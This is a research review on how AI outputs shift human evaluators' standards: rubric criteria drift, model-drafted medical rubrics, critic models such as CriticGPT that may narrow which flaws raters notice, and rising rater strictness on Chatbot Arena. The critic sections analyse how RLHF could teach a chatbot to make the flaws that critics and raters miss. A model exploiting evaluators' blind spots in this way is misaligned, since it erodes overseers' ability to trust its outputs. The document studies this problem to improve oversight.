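Writing criteria without a model's draft doesn't fully remove the model's influence, because people often work out what they want by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers test a chatbot. The chatbot's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the practitioners edited the list and graded outputs as good or bad.

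Two practitioners at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The rule became looser because of how this model behaved. If they then used the new rule to test another model, that model would benefit from a standard based on the first model's outputs.

Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of error they hadn't expected. Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change criteria drift. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen error seems an improvement, since nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Loosening a criterion may also be an improvement if the original was needlessly strict, but it may mean that the person has got used to the errors. One practitioner twice gave an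 output a failing grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, even though his or her opinion had changed.

GPT-4 also influenced the criteria more directly. All nine practitioners asked it to suggest criteria, and eight were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched what they wanted. They usually removed some and added one or two of their own. The suggestions may have matched what they already wanted, or seeing the list may have persuaded them that they had wanted those criteria all along. The two practitioners who graded some outputs before seeing the list found that useful, but a model had produced those outputs too.

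The practitioners had no particular reason to hold firm views on tweets, and nobody graded the same task with a different model's outputs for comparison. Experts may be affected too. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asked domain experts and lay users for criteria before and after they saw outputs. Both groups added criteria afterwards, while some of their earlier themes became less common. The paper suggests that the outputs may have narrowed people's attention, and that liking or disliking an output could change which criteria an expert thinks a task needs.

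### What a model-drafted rubric leaves out

Paying physicians to write rubrics is expensive, so researchers have tried having models write them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches medical sources, breaks the findings into single facts, drafts a rubric and checks it for gaps. They measured what share of the physicians' criteria each model-drafted rubric covered.

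| Rubric drafted by | HealthBench, 254 English conversations | LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The new system | 50.2% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o in one step | about 41% | about 29% |

The GPT-4o figures are calculated from the relative improvements that the paper reports. Even the better system missed half of what the physicians had asked for on HealthBench and two-thirds on LLMEval-Med. But two physicians writing separately would disagree too, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

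The system's rubrics were still good at detecting mistakes. Chen, Maiga and colleagues took good answers and had GPT-4.1 introduce one error into each, such as leaving out a warning or changing how urgently the patient needed care. The system's rubrics scored the original above the altered version more often than GPT-4o's rubrics did, by 7.8 percentage points. A rubric can pass this test and still omit a requirement that only physicians would think to include.

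Suppose a physician working alone would have written ten criteria, but receives a draft that covers five of them. If the physician notices two of the missing criteria, the final rubric still leaves out the other three, much as the model's list of policy topics left out policing and surveillance.

Physicians' rubrics also have faults, so a model's draft isn't always worse. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models check the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as pursuing the wrong objective, making wrong assumptions or being stricter than the question required. But the models often disagreed about which criteria were at fault, and no physician reviewed their judgments. Developers who rewrote every flagged criterion would replace some of the physicians' standards with the models'.

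### How a correct short answer loses points

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics will help with a cold. A doctor replies, "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. See a doctor if you have trouble breathing or aren't better in ten days." A model has also written a 300-word reference answer, and an assistant turns every point in it into a rubric item. The points are made up for this example.

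| Criterion taken from the reference | Points available | Doctor's 24-word answer | Another model's long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics don't treat a cold | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains antibiotic resistance | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists side effects of antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends rest and fluids | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 12 (55%) | 22 (100%) |

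The doctor answered the question correctly and told the patient when to get help, but loses 45% of the points because the answer doesn't resemble the reference. The grader followed the rubric faithfully, so a more careful grader wouldn't help.

This instruction would prevent the loss: "Award points only for the two essential items, the answer about antibiotics and the advice on when to see a doctor. Do not deduct points for leaving out anything else in the reference. Deduct points for false or unsafe statements." Both answers would then score 12 out of 12.

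*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a similar rule for factual questions with several right answers. Its judge accepts a response that names only some of them, as long as it includes no wrong ones. That works for a question such as "Name a river in France", but a medical answer can be dangerous because of what it omits. A medical rubric therefore has to list the essential items while allowing others to be omitted.

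Small differences in wording also matter when a rubric combines several items. A criterion worth 6 points might ask for "at least one of" rest, fluids or a painkiller. An answer that mentions only rest gets all 6. If the author splits the criterion into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. Dixit and Hosseini made this kind of change to HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the models that wrote and graded the answers. Splitting criteria that required "all of" several items raised scores, because answers could get partial credit. When they split both kinds, the ranking of the six models stayed the same. But the ranking included only models, and people who write much shorter answers might lose more points.

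Someone still has to decide which items are essential, and a person who has just read the 300-word reference may think all five are. Whoever writes the rubric could list the essential items before reading any model's answer, then record separately what they add or relax afterwards. They could still add criteria for errors they hadn't foreseen, and later users could see which parts of the standard were set after the writer had read a model's answer.

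## Raters who are shown a critic model's list of flaws

A critic model lists the flaws in an answer to help a rater judge it. There is good evidence that raters who see such a list find more flaws in total. They may also become less likely to notice flaws that aren't on it, though the evidence for this is suggestive, mostly because few experiments have looked for it. If so, training a chatbot on their judgements would do less to discourage those flaws.

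### Why developers built critics

People miss flaws in long or technical work even when checking it is their job. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw inserted into a paper. If raters of chatbot answers miss a flaw, they don't penalize it in their preference labels, and RLHF can produce answers that look good but contain hidden mistakes.

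Researchers at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws, assuming that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Methods that help people judge work they couldn't reliably judge alone are called scalable oversight.

### Flaws in summaries

In the first of OpenAI's two studies, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on criticisms written by hired raters. Other raters then read summaries of one aspect of a long text and wrote down every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of these with a click. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

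Raters with the model's help found about 50% more flaws. They found the deliberately hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without help. The summaries' writers judged valid 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. They also rated model-written summaries more strictly, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without help.

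Assisted raters took about as many criticisms from the model as unassisted raters found by themselves. Their total was only 50% higher than that of unassisted raters, so they must have written about half as many criticisms of their own. This doesn't prove that they noticed fewer flaws, because they didn't need to write out flaws already on the model's list. Saunders and colleagues also counted valid "novel" criticisms, which averaged 0.24 per summary with help and 0.18 without. That difference is within the margin of error, and "novel" seems to mean any flaw other than the hidden one, including flaws copied from the model's list.

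Most of the model's criticisms were about something the summary had left out. A rater who reads many such criticisms may start to give completeness more weight than accuracy or clarity, and so favour longer answers, though the study didn't test for this.

### Bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI built to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings with RLHF.

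The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time. In 60% of comparisons, they preferred a critique a person wrote with CriticGPT's help to one a person wrote alone.

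Critics also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that the more problems a critique listed, the more real bugs it caught and the more it invented. They could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of code passages criticized,

where a larger k favours longer lists. They didn't know which balance would be best for training a chatbot. People working with CriticGPT produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people working alone.

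Assisted contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added new ones. As with the summaries, the list may have been nearly complete, or the contractors may have stopped looking for other flaws.

The version of CriticGPT that used only training, without the search over many critiques, learned to omit from its list many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

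A longer list of flaws also does not always help raters choose the better answer. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running the code. An early critic model did not significantly help them.

### Trials with scientific reviewers

Conferences have since run much larger trials, though none was designed to measure narrowing. At ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, researchers randomly assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers blindly compared 100 revised reviews with the originals and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers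 who had adopted most of the suggestions. Papers whose reviewers were offered feedback were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The system gave reviewers feedback on their comments. It marked vague criticisms for them to make specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions and flagged rude remarks. Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new criticisms, so the trial shows that AI can get reviewers to develop points they have already made, but it doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers find.

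At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32), and the conference accepted about 27% of papers under each policy. Neither policy let reviewers ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, although 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Reviewers could also have begun to notice different flaws without any change in average scores.

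### How the total can rise while attention narrows

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer has ten flaws and an unaided rater finds half of them. When a critic model flags six of the ten, the rater accepts 90% of those but finds only a quarter of the other four.

| | Found without the critic | Found with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The six flaws the critic flags | 3 | 5.4 |
| The four it doesn't flag | 2 | 1 |
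| Total | 5 | 6.4 |

The critic succeeds by the usual measure, since the rater finds 28% more flaws with its list. But the rater is also half as likely to find a flaw that the critic missed. Even a rater who found none of the four flaws the critic missed would still have a total of 5.4, more than without the critic. An experiment that reports only the total therefore can't show that raters have become worse at finding flaws the critic missed.

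### What a chatbot learns from these judgements

Now suppose raters compare two answers, each with at most one flaw, and choose the one in which they find fewer flaws, tossing a coin if they find equally many. All flaws are equally serious. The table uses the detection rates from the example. Its middle column is for a critic that helps raters find the flaws it flags and leaves their detection rate for other flaws at 50%.

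| Comparison | No critic | Critic, no narrowing | Critic, with narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless answer beats one with a flagged flaw | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Flawless answer beats one with an unflagged flaw | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Answer with an unflagged flaw beats one with a flagged flaw | 50% | 70% | 82.5% |

Even without narrowing, a chatbot trained on these labels would learn to make the flaws that the critic misses rather than the ones it flags, because raters catch flagged flaws more often. That might be acceptable, since raters would still penalize unflagged flaws as much as they did before. With narrowing, flawless answers beat answers with an unflagged flaw only 62.5% of the time, so training on the labels discourages that flaw less than it would have if nobody had used a critic.

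The problem could grow over several rounds of training. As the chatbot learned to avoid the flaws on the list, the critic would list fewer of them, and raters might take a short list as a sign of a good answer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

### Code reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list

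The most direct test of narrowing comes from software development. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. The developers reviewed some programs alone, some starting from a ChatGPT review, and some starting from a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

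ChatGPT identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers identified a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as when they worked alone. On average they kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, and their reviews were longer, but most of the extra issues were minor. They also didn't save time or feel more confident.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many unlisted problems the developers found. If they kept 89% of the planted problems on ChatGPT's list, those account for about 37 percentage points of the 50% they found overall. The other 13 points came from the 58% of problems that ChatGPT missed, which means the developers found about 22% of those. That is close to the quarter in the invented example, but it doesn't prove narrowing. The calculation mixes an average with a median, and ChatGPT may have missed the harder problems, which developers working alone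 might rarely find either. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check how often unaided developers found the same problems.

The locations of the developers' comments also suggest narrowing. Across 24 reviews in each condition, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, and those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the comments of developers with ChatGPT's list overlapped more, much as annotators shown the same pre-labels agree more with each other. A team that relies on several raters to catch what others miss loses some of that protection, even if each rater is as thorough as before.

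The experiment was small. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's effect on the odds of finding a planted problem ranges from about halving them to doubling them, so ChatGPT could have helped or hurt substantially.

### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists used computer-aided detection long before people rated chatbots. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether the patient needs further tests. This kind of help suits the task because, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and tired or distracted readers can overlook it. But readers also see some cancers and dismiss them as harmless, and a mark that only directs their attention may not change their minds.

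Computer-aided detection has had mixed results in breast cancer screening. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of the research, cites improvements in cancer detection of up to 20%, but also studies that found no difference. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no benefit. Radiologists detected a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used the software.

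If the software had only added detections to what radiologists would have found anyway, sensitivity couldn't have fallen. Radiologists may have paid less attention to unmarked areas or taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. However, the study was retrospective, so radiologists who used the software may have differed from those who didn't.

A direct test would compare how often readers catch the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, with and without the software. Overall sensitivity can hide opposite changes. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, seven breast radiologists had an average sensitivity of 74% without the software and 73% with it. They may have ignored the marks, or they may have caught more of the marked cancers and missed about as many more of the unmarked ones.

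*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* examined earlier mammograms from women who had been cleared at screening and later turned out to have cancer. Readers recalled some lesions that the software hadn't marked, so they didn't entirely stop looking elsewhere. The software raised the detection rate for barely visible cancers from 22.3% to 30.7%, but it also raised the recall rate for women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. The paper notes that recalling 20–25% of cases at random would have done almost as well on these cancers. A critic could likewise seem to help raters find flaws when it only made them mark down more answers of every kind, which is a reason to include flawless answers in any test.

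The mammography research shows that assistance can fail to improve results, but the size of any effect may be different for people rating chatbots' answers. The software in this last study put at least one mark on about 82% of the cancer-free cases, so experienced readers had good reason to discount its marks. A critic model gives a reason for each complaint, which may make the complaint more persuasive than a mark but also easier to check. Radiologists are also searching for something rare, whereas a chatbot's answer often has several flaws. A rater who has accepted three flaws from the critic's list may feel that the job is done. Flaws that raters miss in an essay may never be discovered, whereas a later diagnosis can reveal a cancer that a radiologist missed.

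Neither the OpenAI studies nor the code-review experiment tested whether raters who stop seeing the critic's lists would still look mainly for the kinds of flaw it used to list.

### Three ways to limit the narrowing

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's list only after they have submitted their own comments. In the invented example, the rater would first find three of the six flaws the critic flags and two of the four it misses. The rater would then see the other three on the critic's list and accept 90% of them. The total would be 7.7 flaws instead of 6.4, and the rater would find as many unflagged flaws as without the list. The ICLR trial used this order, with feedback arriving about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. The experts in the study of teaching videos also scored first.

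Raters who see the critique only after judging may lack the time or motivation to revise their judgment. Most ICLR reviewers who got feedback left their reviews unchanged, and those who had submitted close to the deadline were less likely to make changes. Raters may also prefer to see the critique first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code. A rater who has seen hundreds of critiques may also judge by the critic's criteria before seeing the next one.

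Several critics together miss fewer flaws than one, provided that they differ. In the example, adding a second critic that independently flagged 60% of the ten flaws would leave an average of 1.6 unflagged, compared with four if it had the same blind spots as the first. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with human annotators in the vaccine experiment, so two models from different companies may not be different enough. Saunders and colleagues found that raters reported an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four criticisms and 1.31 with eight, but all the criticisms came from one model, so the result shows the value of a longer list more than that of a second critic. More critics would also produce more invented flaws for raters to reject.

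A developer could plant flaws to measure how much a critic's list narrows what raters notice. OpenAI already had most of the material for this test, because it asked the contractors who inserted bugs to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. A developer could give some raters the critique that missed the bug, give others no critique, and compare how often each group found the bug. If the true rates were 25% and 50%, about 60 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

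Developers could also run such tests during normal work and warn raters who had started catching fewer unlisted flaws. But raters might learn to recognize planted flaws and search mainly for those, so the planted flaws would have to vary and resemble real chatbot mistakes.

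## Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models, and how to measure a change in taste

To find out whether raters' standards change, researchers need people to judge the same things at different times. Votes on Chatbot Arena come close, because the site kept offering some models for months after their makers stopped changing them. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters rejected these models' answers more and more often. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, they still picked the stronger model about as often as before. This is good evidence that their standards rose, but weak evidence about whether they acquired a taste for the way chatbots write.

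### How the study compares votes over time

A Chatbot Arena voter can choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues used the 1,260,967 votes on frozen pairs, in which neither model's version changes. Some of these models were dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and others were open models with a single published set of weights. The study left out models listed under names such as "gemini-pro", because a company can attach such a name to a newer model without telling anyone.

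Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a threshold. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum acceptable quality, r. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r,

and otherwise picks the better answer. Say the qualities are 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks A. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both answers while still thinking that A is better. Closer reading can have the same effect without a higher threshold, if the voter notices flaws that bring A down to 4.5. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. Answers can also fall below the threshold for reasons that have nothing to do with the voter, such as harder questions.

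The overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, going from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models had improved so much that a typical one from the last month would have scored about 78% against a typical one from the first. To remove the effect of this improvement, Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = α_p + β × months since May 2023.

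Each pair of models p has its own constant α_p, called a pair fixed effect, which accounts for how good the two models are. The monthly trend β therefore depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time.

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

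### Whether the voters or something else changed

People might have started asking harder questions, companies might have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, or the website's design might have encouraged rejections. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have reduced the trend if any of these explained it.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
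|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language and difficulty of the questions | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
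| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

New hidden instructions often change the length of a model's answers, so models with stable answer lengths are a useful check. To check the website's effect, Chen and colleagues found 56 changes to the voting page's code and looked for a trend in the periods between them. They still found a rise, but it was clearly smaller, at 1.03 points a month.

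A change in the questions people ask is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the vote log doesn't contain their text. It has only difficulty tags, which a language model assigned to every question by the same criteria, and these could miss a rise in trick questions that most models fail. For questions that people asked very often, Chen and colleagues estimated a rise of 1.61 points a month, but the uncertainty range included zero. They calculate that hidden features would have to be 36 times as important as the measured ones to explain the whole trend, under a common assumption about how much hidden features could matter.

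The last three rows of the table concern who became stricter. The trend persisted when the researchers compared each voter with themselves, but it should have vanished if the early voters had been enthusiasts and the later ones sceptics. Practice at voting may explain part of the rise, which fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month when the researchers adjusted for how many votes a person had already cast. But newcomers also started out stricter than earlier newcomers had, so something outside Arena probably affected them too.

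The log identifies voters only by a scrambled version of their network address. People in the same office can share an address, and one person can use more than one. Some apparent newcomers may therefore have been regular voters on a new connection, which makes the comparison between newcomers and returning voters less reliable.

A voter who had just seen a strong model wasn't harsher in the next comparison. This suggests that standards shifted slowly, as adaptation-level theory predicts, instead of jumping after each impressive answer. But the log doesn't record what other AI systems people used. The average quality of Arena's models also rose in almost a straight line, so the data can't separate its effect from the effects of other things that grew steadily over those months, such as news coverage of AI mistakes.

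### Subtracting the shared change

A company that tracked only its own frozen model on Arena could easily have concluded that the model was getting worse. Eighteen frozen models had enough votes to analyze separately, and for seventeen of them, rejections rose significantly in the pairs that included the model. The average trend was 1.40 points a month.

For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated how much rejections had risen on frozen pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that rise from the model's own rejection rate each month. Suppose rejections on one model's pairs rose from 15% to 22%, while rejections on the other pairs rose by 6 points. The adjusted rate for the last month is 16%, so only one point of the increase is specific to that model. Across the eighteen models, this re-anchoring cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

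Re-anchoring would work equally well if the questions or the website had caused the shared change, so its success adds little evidence that voters did. It is still useful in practice, because someone who gave an answer a thumbs-up in 2023 might have rejected the same answer in 2024, and a developer who pools such labels across years mixes two standards. The developer could correct for this by having people judge a set of fixed models, or preferably fixed answers, in every period. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting the uncorrected figure, since users' needs may really have grown.

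### Why a stable ranking can hide a change in taste

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while ties stayed about as common as before. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the seven and a half months of data (the 95% interval for the change is -1.9 to +1.9 points). In 2023, however, the stronger model's share dropped by several points in the early months, when there were few votes.

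So voters' absolute verdicts became harsher while their relative verdicts held steady. This is the pattern the first section described for people who have got used to better answers without adopting the models' style.

The higher bar could still be partly about style. Voters who had become used to the neat headings of newer models may have found the unchanged models' plain answers unacceptable. Nobody can check this without the text of the answers.

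The flat trend in relative verdicts also doesn't rule out a change in how much voters care about a feature such as bold type. For example, the stronger model in every pair might have an advantage of 0.7 in log-odds from the quality of its answers. It might also use one standard deviation more bold type than its rival in half the pairs, and one standard deviation less in the other half. The weight voters give to this difference could then triple, from 0.1 to 0.3.

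| Pairs | Stronger model's share at the start | Stronger model's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model uses more bold | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Weaker model uses more bold | 64.6% | 59.9% |
| Average | 66.8% | 66.5% |

Voters' taste for bold has tripled, but the average has moved by only 0.3 points. In practice, better models often format more, so the effects wouldn't cancel as completely. Even if the stronger model used more bold in 70% of pairs, though, its average share would rise by only 1.5 points, which is still within the interval that Chen and colleagues report for 2024.

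Re-anchoring wouldn't reveal the change either. A growing taste for bold text would raise some models' ratings and lower others', so there may be no shared rise or fall to subtract.

### A test for a changing style weight

The solution is to estimate the weight of bold type separately for different months, with the answers held fixed. Researchers would save a set of questions, each with two answers, and have people choose between the same answers every month. For pair p in month t,

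log-odds that answer A wins = α_p + δ × t × z_p.

Here z_p is how much more bold type A has than B, in standard deviations. The constant α_p covers everything that made A more or less popular at the start, including any existing taste for bold, so δ measures only the monthly change in that taste. If the taste is strong but steady, δ is zero. The same equation can include lists, length or any other style feature, each with its own δ.

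Style control, the adjustment that voting sites already use, could also produce a style weight for each month from ordinary votes, but that weight depends on what people ask about. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold type went with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and government, but only 15% higher odds on education. These figures are uncertain, but if they are right and questions about politics went from 20% to 60% of a mixture of these two subjects, the overall figure would rise from about 23% to about 42% without any change in taste.

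Suppose researchers write two versions of each answer with the same words, but one has one standard deviation more bold type. In January, raters pick the bolder version 54% of the time, about what the French votes suggest. In December, they pick it 60% of the time. The log-odds have risen from 0.160 to 0.405, so δ is 0.245 ÷ 11, or about 0.022 a month. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance with 1,000 independent votes in each of the two months, but it easily could with 200.

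The set should also include answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Researchers can only measure the style features they think of, and raters may have come to prefer something harder to measure, such as a reassuring tone. If raters increasingly prefer chatbot answers to human ones of similar length, formatting and accuracy, that would point to a broader change in taste. The table uses invented figures to show how three kinds of change would look in a simple case, where raters choose the better answer and separately say whether each one is acceptable.

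| Measure | January | December, if only the bar rises | December, if only the taste for bold grows | December, if only the taste for chatbot wording grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer acceptable | 17% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Bolder version chosen | 54% | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| Chatbot answer chosen over human one | 57% | 57% | 57% | 63% |

Real results would be messier because a rater who comes to expect bold type may also start calling plain answers unacceptable. The chatbot's share could also fall if raters turn against its wording, as some people did with "delve".

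A rough version of the test is already possible for one style feature, length, because Arena's log records the length of every answer, though not the text. Chen and colleagues controlled for length but did not estimate whether its weight changed from month to month. Someone could do that with the same public file, though the questions would still vary.

### Telling a change in taste from noise

People often change their minds for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often. They repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled so that people wouldn't remember the choices. On average,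 people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

People choosing between chatbot answers may depart from their usual choice about 20% of the time, which means that, on average, they would choose differently on two occasions 32% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same saved pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when their original preference had been slight, which is also when a style feature is most likely to decide the vote.

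A count of how many raters changed their minds therefore can't show that taste has changed. Suppose 1,000 raters judge a pair twice in January, and 160 switch to the bolder version while another 160 switch away from it. When they judge it again in December, 190 have switched to the bolder version since their first vote and 130 have switched away. Both times 320 raters changed their answer, but only in December did more switch to the bolder version than away from it. That net shift of 60 raters is the evidence of a new taste. The January repeat is needed to show how much switching to expect without a change in taste.

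Repeat judgements also help distinguish a change in taste from an increase in consistency. Raters who become more careful will seem to care more about everything. For example, the share choosing the version with more bold type might rise from 54% to 56%, while the share choosing a correct answer over a wrong one rises from 69% to 77%. Both log-odds have grown by half, so the raters probably haven't come to value bold type more relative to accuracy. They have probably just become more consistent, in which case their repeat judgements should match more often.

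*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a similar design to check its annotators, who rated how alike two answers were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and also saw a few pairs of identical answers. Identical pairs would be useful in a study of taste too, since a rater who confidently prefers one answer in such a pair isn't reading carefully.

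Even a consistent lean could have a cause other than AI. Many people in the kidney study relied increasingly on whichever factor mattered most to them, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they thought. Raters who judge answers every month could simplify in the same way and give more weight to bold type. Each month's panel should therefore include some newcomers, and showing that AI caused the lean requires a comparison group that does the same judging with different exposure to AI.

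### An experiment on the cause

The experiment Chen and colleagues propose (see the first section) would test whether exposure to better AI raises people's standards. To test whether people also come to prefer the style they are exposed to, researchers could randomly give each person one of four assistants for a month: a strong or a weak model, writing either with headings, lists and bold type or in plain paragraphs.

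Everyone would judge the same pairs blind before and after that month, and again after a delay. If good AI raises people's standards, those with the strong model should call more answers unacceptable than those with the weaker one, whichever format they had. Exposure might also, or instead, change taste, in which case people with the formatted assistants should choose formatted answers more often than people with the plain ones, whichever model they had.

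*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows why the delay matters. In its early experiments, people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for their next such conversation. But they made that choice immediately, so the effect may have come from the experience being recent. The paper therefore followed up with a month-long experiment.

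The saved answers should come from people and from models that none of the participants had been given, so that nobody recognizes their own assistant. Participants would also keep reading AI text elsewhere. Random assignment should spread that exposure evenly across the groups, but the exposure would still make their experiences more alike and the effect harder to detect. If people who hate lists stop using the formatted assistant, those who remain will seem to have learned to like lists, so the researchers would need to follow up with the dropouts too.

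If the groups' true rates of choosing the bolder version were 54% and 60%, the experiment would need roughly 1,100 independent choices per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Trials that come close

The closest existing experiment is about warmth rather than formatting. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

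At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people with a friendly version found it somewhat less engaging than before and people with a cold version found it more engaging. Their helpfulness ratings did not converge in this way.

In terms of the loop model from the first section, the people with the cold versions moved towards the style they were exposed to, and those with the friendly versions moved away from theirs. If formatting works the same way, heavy exposure to lists could make them less appealing, and the loop would weaken by itself. But each person rated only their own version, so the ratings don't show whether anyone's choice between the two styles would have changed. Someone can get used to a cold assistant and still prefer a friendly one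 when offered both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,364 Americans discuss personal problems for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Afterwards, the flattering-AI group was slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral-AI group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the difference may lie in how they judged those people. This is some evidence that an AI's manner can raise the standard people apply to human conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues measured preference separately, by asking 500 other people to try all three AIs, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. The study would have shown whether exposure changed this preference if the people in the three-week trial had also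 made the choice.

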